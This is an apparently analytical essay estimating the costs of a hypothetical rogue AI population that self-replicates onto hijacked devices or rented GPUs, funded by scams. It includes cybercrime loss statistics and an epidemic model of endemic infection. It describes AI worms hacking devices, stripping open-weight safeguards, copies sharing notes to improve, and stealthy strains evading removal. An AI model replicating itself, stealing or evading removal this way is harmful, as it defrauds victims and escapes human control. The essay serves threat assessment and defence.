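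The 20% row doesn't fit the nuisance scenario well, because a population that could afford two million H100s would have a great deal of power, and the scenario assumes that its power stays bounded. The row could still apply if most of the money went to human launchers, as some of it does in Ånestrand's story, or if nobody would rent the copies that many chips. Even 5% would need one of these explanations.

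### Victims whom somebody would have robbed anyway

Displacement reduces all these estimates. Botnet researcher Michael Bailey told Engadget that he expects AI to "redistribute" the work of creating botnets, which suggests that rogue AIs would partly replace human criminals. For example, millions of cheap TV boxes already relay strangers' internet traffic without their owners' knowledge, according to Centrum.cz, and an owner whose box passed from a human gang to a rogue AI might be no worse off.

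The correction matters more when the harm ratio is low. On GovAI's figures, each dollar that criminals take comes with about 45 cents of response costs, so each dollar of theft that no longer happens saves the victim about $1.50. If every dollar a rogue AI gains displaces 50 cents of human crime, people save about 75 cents. A harm ratio of 3 then falls to 2.25, a quarter less, while a ratio of 50 falls only to 49.25. If every dollar displaced a full dollar of human crime, the ratio of 3 would fall to 1.5 and the ratio of 50 to 48.5.

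Displacement therefore matters a lot for scams and very little for small break-ins with expensive repairs. We have no good measurement of how strong it would be. It should be weak among the poorer victims described earlier, because human scammers ignore them, and strong among retired people with large savings, whom gangs already target. Some displaced criminals would also move on to other victims, which would reduce the saving.

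### Does society lose what the victim loses?

When a burglar steals $100, the victim loses $100 and the burglar gains it. Economists call this a transfer. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that theft still makes society poorer, because thieves use time and tools to steal and everyone else spends money on locks and police. Those resources could have produced something useful.

When a rogue AI steals $100 and spends it on renting computing power, the hosting company receives the money but gives up chip time and electricity, which the AI uses to find its next victim. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle, society loses only the electricity and the wear on the chips. But rents in 2026 suggest that chips are scarce, in which case another customer goes without them and the loss is close to the full $100.

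Most of what a self-sustaining population takes is therefore a real loss to society, unlike much of what human thieves take. This also weakens the case for subtracting displaced crime. If a rogue AI steals $1 billion that human gangs would otherwise have stolen, the victims lose the same amount, but $1 billion of computing power is wasted, whereas the gangs would have spent part of the money on things that people wanted. Society gets something back only if the former scammers, many of them trafficked, then do useful work. Money that a copy sends to the person who launched it is still a transfer, although few people would think that person's enjoyment of the money offsets any of the harm.

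### Adding defence and indirect costs

The next table combines these costs. Losses and repairs for the two renting populations are calculated with harm ratios of 3 to 10, assuming that half of the gains displace human crime. Extra defence is a guessed share of the $100 billion that GovAI estimates the world spends now, at 0–1% in the first row, 1–5% in the second and 5–20% in the third.

Indirect costs are even harder to estimate. They may well exceed the direct losses, as Lukosiute and colleagues warned, so the second and third rows include indirect costs of between half and twice the total for losses and repairs. The first row includes up to $0.9 billion, roughly the value of the time people would lose if worried website operators doubled the share of visitors who get an image puzzle.

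| Population | Losses and repairs | Extra defence | Indirect costs | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two million hijacked TV boxes | $0.05 billion | $0–1 billion | $0–0.9 billion | $0.05–2 billion |
| 10,000 rented H100s | $0.6–2.4 billion | $1–5 billion | $0.3–4.9 billion | $2–12 billion |
| 100,000 rented H100s | $6–24 billion | $5–20 billion | $3–49 billion | $14–93 billion |

In the first row, nearly all of the possible cost comes from how other people react to the botnet. If news of it led companies to raise their security spending by 1%, they would spend an extra $1 billion a year to guard against a population that does $54 million of damage.

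These totals exclude rare disasters such as another NotPetya. They also exclude the extra worm damage that Halstead and Righetti forecast, because people write those worms. But if a few destructive copies raised the average by even $1 billion, the lowest total in the first row would be about 20 times as high.

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. The second row's total is at most about 0.01% of that, and the third row's at most about 0.1%. A cost of $5 billion a year, near the middle of the second row's range, would be about 60 cents for each person on Earth.

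Societies already put up with larger losses. In the survey behind GovAI's figure for individuals, bank and card fraud cost $38 per American adult. Adjusting that for inflation and scaling it to the world, as GovAI did with its total, gives about $48 billion a year. The second row is 4% to 25% of that amount, and the top of the third row is nearly double it. Shop theft is probably larger still. If shops worldwide sold about $30 trillion of goods a year and thieves took 0.5% of them, shops would lose $150 billion. Both inputs are round guesses, but shop theft would exceed the second row even if the result were several times too high.

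These comparisons make a rogue population look slightly less harmful than it would be. Shops spread their losses over all their customers through slightly higher prices, and banks refund most card fraud, but a rogue population's victims would often have to bear the whole loss themselves.

### The input that matters most

The total depends most on the amount of computing power, for which estimates range from 40 to 100,000 H100s, a factor of 2,500. Raising the harm ratio from 3 to 50 multiplies the total by about 17, and going from the lowest rent to the highest multiplies it by a little over 2. In the worked examples, displacement reduces the cost by at most half.

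The population's computing power depends in turn more on which machines it can use than on how many. If 1% of the devices in the Kimwolf-sized fleet were gaming PCs instead of TV boxes, those 20,000 PCs would provide as much computing power as 5,000 H100s, about 125 times as much as all the other devices combined. The number of infected devices would hardly change, so researchers who only counted devices could miss nearly all of the population's capacity. They could narrow the estimate more by finding out what hardware the copies run on.

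## Have cybercrime losses outgrown the digital economy?

A rogue AI population would add to cybercrime losses that are already rising fast. Losses reported to the FBI grew about 19-fold between 2015 and 2025, but people also shopped, paid and invested online far more over that period. If a town's shops sell twice as much and lose twice as much to theft, they still lose the same share of their sales.

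### What to divide by

A fair comparison divides cybercrime losses by the amount criminals could have stolen. National output is the easiest denominator to find, and using it adjusts for inflation. But online activity has grown faster than the economy, so losses would rise relative to output even if the internet were no more dangerous than before.

Online sales are a better denominator for losses from stolen card details and undelivered goods, but a poor one for investment scams, which take people's savings. For payment fraud, the best denominator is the value of electronic payments, because those are what fraudsters steal from. Card spending is more useful than a total for all payments, which would include huge transfers between banks that no consumer scam touches.

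The losses in the table come from the FBI's *2019 Internet Crime Report* and, for 2020 onwards, its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The figures for US output and online retail sales are rounded from official statistics.

| Year | Reported losses | US output | US online sales | Losses per $100,000 of output | Losses per $1,000 of online sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.1 billion | $18.3 trillion | $340 billion | $6 | $3 |
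| 2016 | $1.5 billion | $18.8 trillion | $390 billion | $8 | $4 |
| 2017 | $1.4 billion | $19.6 trillion | $450 billion | $7 | $3 |
| 2018 | $2.7 billion | $20.7 trillion | $510 billion | $13 | $5 |
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | $21.5 trillion | $570 billion | $16 | $6 |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | $21.4 trillion | $820 billion | $20 | $5 |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | $23.7 trillion | $960 billion | $29 | $7 |
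| 2022 | $10.3 billion | $26.0 trillion | $1,040 billion | $40 | $10 |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $27.7 trillion | $1,110 billion | $45 | $11 |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $29.3 trillion | $1,190 billion | $57 | $14 |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $30.8 trillion | $1,230 billion | $68 | $17 |

Reported losses rose about 11-fold relative to output and about fivefold relative to online sales. If losses had grown only as fast as online sales since 2015, they would have been about $4 billion in 2025. Growth in the digital economy therefore explains a good part of the rise, but far from all.

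The result depends on the starting year, though. The FBI received reports of about $1 billion in losses in both 2010 and 2015, while online sales roughly doubled. Anyone who had made this comparison in 2015 would have concluded that the internet was getting safer.

### More complaints, or bigger losses?

Complaints to the FBI rose from 288,012 in 2015 to 1,008,597 in 2025, a factor of 3.5, while online sales grew by a factor of 3.6. Losses outgrew online sales because the average loss per complaint rose from about $3,800 to $20,699.

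Better reporting is a weak explanation for the whole rise. More victims filing complaints wouldn't necessarily raise the average loss, yet between 2020 and 2024 complaints to the FBI rose by only 9% while reported losses quadrupled. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received fraud reports from about 2.6 million consumers in both 2023 and 2024, while losses reported to the FBI rose by a third.

Reporting could still matter if the people who lost the most became more willing to come forward. Reporting rates had room to rise. When the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware group's systems, it found that only about 20% of the group's victims had told the police, according to the FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2023* (2024).

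The early totals may also be too low. In an annual report from the mid-2010s, the FBI said it left out losses above $100,000 if the complaint didn't support them. If its analysts have since accepted more of the large claims, part of the rise in the average loss comes from a change in bookkeeping.

Complaint counts are also an imperfect measure, because a surge in one nearly harmless scam can raise the number of complaints by several per cent and pull the average loss down. In 2024 the FBI received 59,271 complaints about fake road-toll messages, with total losses of $129,624, or about $2 per complaint, according to its *2024 IC3 Annual Report*.

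Reported losses rose 26% in 2025, from $16.6 billion to $20.877 billion. This increase looks different from those of earlier years because complaints grew by 17% and the average loss by only 7%. More of it could therefore come from people reporting more of the crimes, although an increase in crime would produce the same pattern.

### Cryptocurrency prices and new kinds of crime

More than half of the losses reported in 2025, about $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency. When coin prices rise, the theft of coins that a victim already owned causes a larger dollar loss. The price matters less when a scammer persuades someone to convert $50,000 of savings into cryptocurrency, because the loss is $50,000 whatever a coin costs. High prices may still help the scammer by making a fake investment more believable.

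Cryptocurrency prices can't explain the overall trend in reported losses. In 2022, Bitcoin's price fell by more than half, yet reported losses rose by about half. In 2025, losses involving cryptocurrency grew by 22%, while all other losses grew by 31%.

New categories have a limited effect on the total because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so a new category mostly takes complaints from existing ones. The charity fraud category, which the FBI added in 2025, accounts for less than $8 million in losses.

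New kinds of crime, by contrast, add losses that didn't exist before. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019) lists the FBI's figures for losses from business email compromise, which rose from $246 million in 2015 to almost $1.3 billion in 2018. This crime accounted for about two thirds of the growth in total losses over those three years. The growth was real, but it came from criminals finding a new method rather than from every online activity becoming riskier.

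### Payment fraud as a share of payments

Card fraud gives a very different picture. It hardly appears in the FBI's data, because people who find a strange charge on their card usually call the bank. Banks record these losses as they refund them, so their figures depend much less on whether victims contact the police.

A 2019 study by Anderson and colleagues found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value since 2012 but had fallen slightly as a proportion of payments. Clayton, one of the researchers, said that British card fraud on purchases made online, by phone or by post had doubled, while the volume of payments had more than doubled. He credited chip-and-PIN cards and better fraud-detection software, and saw the same pattern in the United States and the rest of Europe.

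For British cards, the finding has become stronger. UK Finance puts card fraud at 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 and 5.7p in 2025, a fall of about a third. Losses fell slightly over the same period, from £618 million to £595 million, even though these ratios imply that card spending grew by about 40%. UK Finance's ratios for 2017 to 2019 don't fit its loss figures well, so the 2016 and 2025 ratios are more reliable than those in the middle of the series.

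But the number of card fraud cases more than doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, because extra checks such as one-time passcodes limit what a thief can take from each card. Criminals now trick people into revealing the passcodes, but they have to trick many more people to steal the same amount. Each victim has to cancel a card and wait for a new one, and the loss figures don't include this inconvenience.

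Card fraud also excludes authorised fraud, in which victims make the payments themselves. Comparable British figures for authorised fraud begin in 2020, after Anderson and colleagues' study. The next table includes them and divides all losses by card spending, which can be calculated from UK Finance's losses and ratios. Bank transfers would be a better denominator for authorised fraud, so the last two columns are only a rough guide.

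| Year | Card fraud per £100 of card spending | Authorised fraud per £100 | All payment fraud per £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.6p | 5.6p | 16p |
| 2023 | 5.8p | 4.8p | 12p |
| 2025 | 5.7p | 5.5p | 12p |

Even with authorised fraud included, British payment fraud has fallen by about a quarter relative to card spending since 2020. Part of that fall comes from the pandemic, which held down spending in 2020. Nearly all of the fall came before 2023, and authorised fraud has since risen almost to its 2020 share.

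Ireland had a worse year. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of fraudulent payments barely rose, so the average fraudulent payment must have been much larger. The total value of payments is very unlikely to have grown by 27%, so fraud probably took a larger share of it. Still, fraud affects only about one Irish payment in 10,000, and a single year in a small country may not mean much.

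### Which losses have outrun the digital economy?

Losses from investment scams have clearly outgrown the digital economy. Losses reported to the FBI rose 2.6-fold, from $3.31 billion in 2022 to $8.65 billion in 2025, while online sales grew by about 18%. Americans' savings would be a fairer comparison, but they also grew far more slowly than the losses.

The pattern of growth changed in 2025, when complaints about investment scams rose by 52% and the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. Scammers may have started to target people with less money, as one would expect if cheap AI conversation made those people worth the effort. Another possible explanation is that victims with smaller losses have become more willing to complain.

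Reported losses from fake technical support have grown even faster, from $54 million in 2019 to $2.13 billion in 2025, or about 40-fold. Complaints grew only 3.5-fold, so most of the increase again comes from larger losses per complaint.

Business email compromise used to belong in this group but no longer does. Reported losses rose by only 3% between 2023 and 2025, less than online sales did. Clayton predicted in 2019 that this crime would decline once "the accountants regain the upper hand", but its growth has only slowed.

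Even excluding investment scams, losses reported to the FBI rose by about 75% between 2022 and 2025.

British losses divide in a similar way. UK Finance separates scams that redirect a payment the victim already meant to make, for example with a false invoice, from scams in which the victim chooses to pay for something that doesn't exist. Redirection scams fell from more than half of losses from payments that victims authorised in 2020 to less than a quarter in 2025. Losses from the second kind rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million, and those from investment scams alone rose by 40%, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*.

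One reason is that banks can do more about payment redirection than about investment scams. When someone tries to pay a solicitor, the bank can check whether the name on the receiving account matches the solicitor's. That check doesn't help if the victim intends to pay a fake investment company and knows its name. Investment scams also often begin with small payments that look normal.

### Did anything change when language models arrived?

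Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI grew more slowly after capable language models became widely available in late 2022 and early 2023. They rose by an average of 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 43% a year from 2019 to 2022. The pandemic probably inflated the earlier rate by pushing more of life online.

Losses also didn't jump in the types of fraud where AI might be expected to help most. British losses from people posing as banks, the police and other organisations were the lowest since 2020, and false invoices also reached their lowest level, even though language models and voice cloning should make it easier to impersonate an organisation or a chief executive. The share of British businesses reporting a breach hasn't risen either.

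The FBI's new count of complaints that mention AI doesn't settle the question, because there is no 2024 count to compare it with. Even if AI caused all $893 million in AI-related losses, total losses in 2025 would still have risen by about 20% without it, instead of 26%. But victims often don't know that AI was involved, so the true effect could be larger.

Attacks may have increased more than losses. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks and wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report, says that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Total British fraud losses rose by 4%. BioCatch has a commercial reason to stress the threat, but both figures can be right if banks stopped most of the extra attempts. In that case, AI might raise the cost of defence long before it raised losses, and loss figures would miss that effect.

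The loss data couldn't yet show a moderate effect from AI. Since 2019, yearly growth in losses reported to the FBI has varied between 20% and 64%. If AI had raised losses by 20% over three years, it would have added only about six percentage points a year to growth, which a slowdown after the pandemic could easily have hidden. There is also no similar country without language models to use as a comparison.

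Delays also hide recent changes. UK Finance logs many scams long after they begin, so some of the record losses for 2025 come from scams that started before current models existed, and some scams that AI helped to start in 2025 won't appear in the data until 2027 or later.

The effect of a rogue population would be just as hard to see in the yearly totals. If losses kept growing by 26% a year, ordinary growth would add 1% in about two weeks, 5% in two and a half months and 20% in less than ten months. Even if a rogue population raised losses by 20%, the totals would look much as they would have under the existing trend about ten months later.

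## Would the burden level off or compound?

Total losses from cybercrime keep growing, but infections from any one piece of malware tend to spread fast, decline, and then persist for years at a lower level. A rogue population that followed the same pattern would become a fairly steady expense. The expense would grow if the population kept growing or if each copy became more costly to live with.

### Three infections that nobody eradicated

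Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Estimates of its peak in early 2009 range from about 9 million to 15 million machines. Security companies and internet registries then blocked the web addresses through which infected machines received commands, and the worm's makers lost control of it. According to Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten's *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, and national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

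Conficker infections fell from 9 million to 1 million in six years, or about 31% a year and 0.1% a day. The decline may have been slow partly because internet providers saw little point in chasing a worm that no longer did anything. Conficker is a good precedent for how long infections last but a poor one for how much harm the survivors do, because a rogue AI would keep working without orders.

The Mirai botnet spread through cameras and routers with default passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) found that Mirai settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices within weeks of its release in August 2016. In November someone added a way to infect another kind of router, and the number rose to about 600,000. By the end of February 2017 it had fallen to roughly 100,000. Restarts and repairs by internet providers cleared many devices, and three Americans pleaded guilty in December 2017. But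 they had already published the source code, and other people have built new botnets from it ever since.

Kimwolf also descends from Mirai, through its parent botnet, Aisuru. It had more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025 and briefly ranked above Google on a chart of top websites, according to Cybernews. XLab, a Chinese security research group, reported that outsiders took down its command addresses at least three times in December 2025, after which its operators moved the addresses to a blockchain. Synthient, another firm that studied it, saw it grow back from almost nothing to about two million devices within days of one takedown. Some of these devices left the factory with an unprotected debugging port, according to Centrum.cz, and a takedown doesn't close it. Kimwolf is too new for anyone to know how much of it will be left in six years.

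### Where an infection settles

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows why infections often level off. Suppose that K devices are open to attack and N of them are infected. Each infected device infects b others per day when nearly all the targets are still free, and defenders clean a share d of the infected devices each day. New infections slow down as free targets run out, so the daily change in N is

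bN(1 − N/K) − dN.

The population stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

N = K × (1 − d/b).

This is the endemic level, the steady size at which new infections and removals balance. If d is greater than b, the infection dies out.

Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator's doubling time to be measured in days. Suppose it starts at five days and defenders remove 10% of copies a day. Doubling in five days takes net growth of about 0.14 a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 5), and adding the removal rate of 0.1 gives a b of about 0.24. The population levels off at about 58% of K. Starting from 100 copies, with K at two million, it would get halfway to that level in about ten weeks.

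The 10% rate is realistic for Mirai. In the study of quarantined customers described earlier, infections disappeared at about 10% a day when customers received no notice and about 18% a day when their provider quarantined them. The table shows the effect of different rates, assuming one copy per device and room for two million copies.

| Removed each day | Share of K infected | Infected devices | Devices cleaned each day |
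|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 1.58 million | 79,000 |
| 10% | 58% | 1.16 million | 116,000 |
| 15% | 37% | 740,000 | 111,000 |
| 20% | 16% | 320,000 | 65,000 |
| 24% or more | 0% | none | none |

The last column matters because owners pay for clean-ups. Raising the removal rate from 5% to 10% a day cuts the population by about a quarter but increases the number of clean-ups by almost half, because the remaining copies have more free devices to infect. Clean-ups start to fall only when the removal rate passes about 12% a day. If repairs cost much more than the infections themselves, as with the small firm's server, a moderate effort could cost more than doing almost nothing. A strong effort would cost less than either if it got close to the 24% threshold.

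The model crudely treats all devices alike and assumes that a cleaned device can be infected again, which is true of a TV box with an open port but not of a computer that has installed a fix. The Mirai rates may also be far too optimistic for an AI stored on a device's disk. If removal were as slow as it was for Conficker, the population would reach more than 99% of K.

### What could raise the level?

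A better model can raise b by succeeding more often. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a test of a self-spreading agent that found a vulnerability about 80% of the time, exploited it in 53% of those cases, and then copied itself in 88%, using some ready-made tools. Multiplying the three gives an overall success rate of about 37%. Exploiting the vulnerability is the weakest step, so an improvement there would raise the overall rate most.

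Better models may also be smaller, which increases K because more machines can run them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Palisade's results, reports that a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6–19% of attempts, while a newer Qwen model with only 27 billion succeeded in 33%. Developers can't easily prevent self-replication by training open-weight models to refuse. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Engadget that there is no robust way to stop such a model from acting as a worm, because almost any published method for removing its safeguards works.

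The supply of insecure devices could grow too. If K rose by 10% a year and nothing else changed, the number of infected devices would also rise by 10% a year. New security cameras and video-conferencing equipment increasingly contain chips for running small AI models, and TechRadar reports that Anthropic considers them prime targets. Each of these devices could do much more work than a TV box, so the population's computing power could grow faster than its numbers.

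Copies could also learn from each other. When Anthropic's 9-billion-parameter model passed notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting itself up rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz. If b rose in proportion, the infected share of K would go from 58% to between 69% and 78% with 10% removal a day, and from 16% to between 38% and 55% with 20% removal. Learning would therefore increase the infected share most when removal is already close to the rate needed for eradication. It would also raise that rate from 24% a day to between 32% and 45%.

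Success rates can't exceed 100%, so this kind of learning has a limit. Even at that limit, the population would fill 81% of K with 10% removal. The proportional assumption is also generous, since a copy that fails the first time can try again, and notes about one device may be useless on the next. Bailey points out that a botnet would need to retrain its models to change its own behaviour the way some worms do, which Anthropic didn't attempt. But notes are only text, so copies could share them widely, and cleaning one device wouldn't erase what the others had learned from it.

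A population that rents computers doesn't depend on insecure devices, so income limits its size. Suppose that a copy costs $70 a day to run, about the price of renting an H100 at $3 an hour, and that the first copies each earn $170 a day. They can spend the surplus on more copies, so the population compounds for a while. But the supply of victims and of accounts to receive the money is limited. If average earnings fall by $1 a day for every 1,000 copies, growth stops at 100,000 copies, when each earns just enough to pay its rent. A better model that raised each copy's earnings by $100 a day would allow 200,000. Reinvesting income would therefore get the population to its limit sooner, but further growth would depend on something raising the limit.

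### What could lower it?

Automated patching makes K smaller and can also make the remaining targets harder to find. Suppose it fixed half of all vulnerable devices. If copies spend most of their time setting themselves up on new hosts, b hardly changes and the infected population halves, from 58% of the original K to 29%. If they spend most of their time searching, b halves as well, and the population falls to about 8%. The second case fits Mirai, which scanned the internet for victims. The first fits Anthropic's test better, because its small model would spend more than a day setting itself up on each TV box. Patching would then help defenders less against a rogue AI than it did against older worms, at least until the AI could set itself up faster.

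Rules on new devices matter more where makers no longer patch old ones. Britain's PSTI Act bans easily guessable default passwords on connected devices. Standard Android protects the debugging port that Kimwolf exploited by requiring the owner to switch debugging on and approve each new connection. Rules like these take effect only as people replace old devices. If households threw out a seventh of their insecure boxes each year and every replacement was secure, K would halve in about four and a half years. But off-brand boxes from unofficial sellers are the least likely to follow the rules, and some buyers would replace one insecure box with another.

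Payment checks would do little against copies running on hijacked devices but a lot against those that pay rent. In the example above, if banks blocked half of all thefts, the first copies would earn $85 a day instead of $170, and the population would settle at 30,000 copies instead of 100,000. The population would fall proportionally more than income because the rent would stay the same. If banks blocked more than about 59% of thefts, no copy could cover its rent.

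Copies also become easier to find when they multiply. TechRadar reports Anthropic's view that an AI worm can't spread both stealthily and quickly, because the large files it sends to each new host are easy to notice. A copy that spread the transfer over several days would be harder to detect but would reproduce more slowly.

Several rogue populations would compete for the same devices, so the burden would not grow in proportion to their number. Mirai removed rival malware from the devices it infected and closed the ports it had used to get in. Human criminals would do the same to rogue AIs, and Kimwolf's operators already control many of the devices a rogue AI would target.

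But competition also favours copies that are hard to remove. A second strain might spread at half the speed, with b at 0.12, but hide so well that defenders remove only 4% of it a day. On its own, it would settle at 67% of K, compared with 58% for the faster strain. If the two competed for the same devices, the slow strain would keep growing past 58%. The fast strain would then lose hosts faster than it gained them and die out. Owners would have more infected devices than before, but each copy would have to stay quiet to survive, which would limit what it could steal.

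These forces could raise or lower the level, but most of them move it to a new value rather than make it grow indefinitely. The most likely source of a long rise is a steady supply of better open-weight models, because each one can raise b, K and income at once. Defenders get better AI too, but they have to install it on millions of devices, while a rogue population needs to download a new model only once and can then pass it on.

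### A stable population can get more expensive

The yearly burden is the number of copies multiplied by the harm each one does, plus total spending on defence. The epidemic model covers only the number of copies. If the Kimwolf-sized fleet described earlier persuaded twice as many of the people it talked to, it would steal $44 million a year instead of $22 million without infecting another device, so a count of infected devices would not show the increase.

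Defence spending can rise even if the population and the harm per copy stay level, because companies add a check when a new kind of attack appears and rarely remove it afterwards. Email providers, for example, kept their filters on after the Storm botnet died. A manager who drops a check saves a little money but gets the blame if a break-in follows. It is also hard to tell whether a year was quiet because the threat has gone or because the check is working. If a rogue population can't be removed completely, the cautious choice would usually be to keep the check.

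How far these costs build up depends on how quickly people retire old defences. Suppose that fear of rogue AIs leads the world to add new defences every year, and that each year's additions cost $1 billion a year to run. If people retire 10% of the accumulated defences annually, the running cost levels off at about $10 billion a year. If they retire only 2%, it levels off at $50 billion. After ten years the two cases would still look similar, at about $6.5 billion and $9.1 billion a year, so it would be hard to tell from the first decade where the cost was heading.

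More defences may be retired than that. Google replaced its distorted-text puzzles with checks that most people pass faster, and software can take over work that security staff do now. Some of the new defences would also stop human criminals, a benefit that should be set against what the defences cost. Anderson and colleagues found much the same balance between losses and defence spending in 2019 as in 2012, so past data don't show defence costs growing out of control. But neither study covered a threat that could learn to get past new checks without a person working on it, and constantly replacing checks would cost more than continuing to use the old ones.

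### Here to stay, or familiar botnet control?

Anthropic's researchers advise people to harden their systems against AI worms "but also prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. They argue that each copy could keep itself going and work out how to take over an unfamiliar device, so there would be no server to seize and no fixed list of targets to protect. Guan and colleagues add that new infections cost nothing when a worm runs on stolen computing power, so even nearly worthless machines are worth taking, while defenders pay for every machine they protect.

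Bailey told Engadget that the right response is mostly to install fixes, isolate devices and use good passwords, and that little of this is special to AI. He expects even a capable agent to struggle against a well-protected device. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security expert who criticised Palisade's test environments, says in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that malware has copied itself between machines for decades, and that a company with even moderate monitoring would notice the huge files that a large model has to send. Ciaran Martin said that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make", according to Geo News.

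Bailey could be right about the methods even if Anthropic is right that the infections would last. Anthropic mostly proposes old methods, such as having internet providers warn infected customers and limit them to a short list of safe websites. Such methods control botnets without eradicating them, as with Conficker, which remained on a million machines.

The main disagreement is over whether the old methods would keep working as well as they have. Bailey expects most devices to run only a small coordinating program. If only a few machines could run a model good enough to plan new break-ins, defenders could concentrate on those machines, and the rest would stop spreading, much as Conficker became useless once its makers lost control. If every host, or every small group of hosts, could run such a model, defenders would have to clean them one by one. Anthropic's test doesn't settle this, because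 GLM-5.2 directed the replication from a separate server. That favours Bailey's view for now, but it would no longer do so if small models improved as fast as Anthropic projects.

If a population appeared, investigators could look for signs of whether its burden would level off or compound. After a takedown of its most powerful machines, they could check whether the remaining devices still infected new ones. They could also record how it reached new kinds of device. Mirai's developers had to prepare its software for each new type of processor, so it spread to new kinds of device in batches, when somebody released an update. An AI that adapted by itself would reach them at irregular times, with different methods in different places. If later copies needed fewer attempts than earlier ones on the same hardware, they would probably be learning from each other.

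Investigators could learn very little from fast early growth about whether the burden would level off. In the example with a five-day doubling time, a population at a tenth of its endemic level would still double in about five and a half days, and few investigators could count hidden copies well enough to notice the difference. At half the endemic level, the doubling time would be ten days, and the slowdown would be much easier to see. They would still need to track the number of vulnerable devices as well as infected ones, because a population that had stopped growing could start again when a new model or a new kind of insecure device raised its limit.
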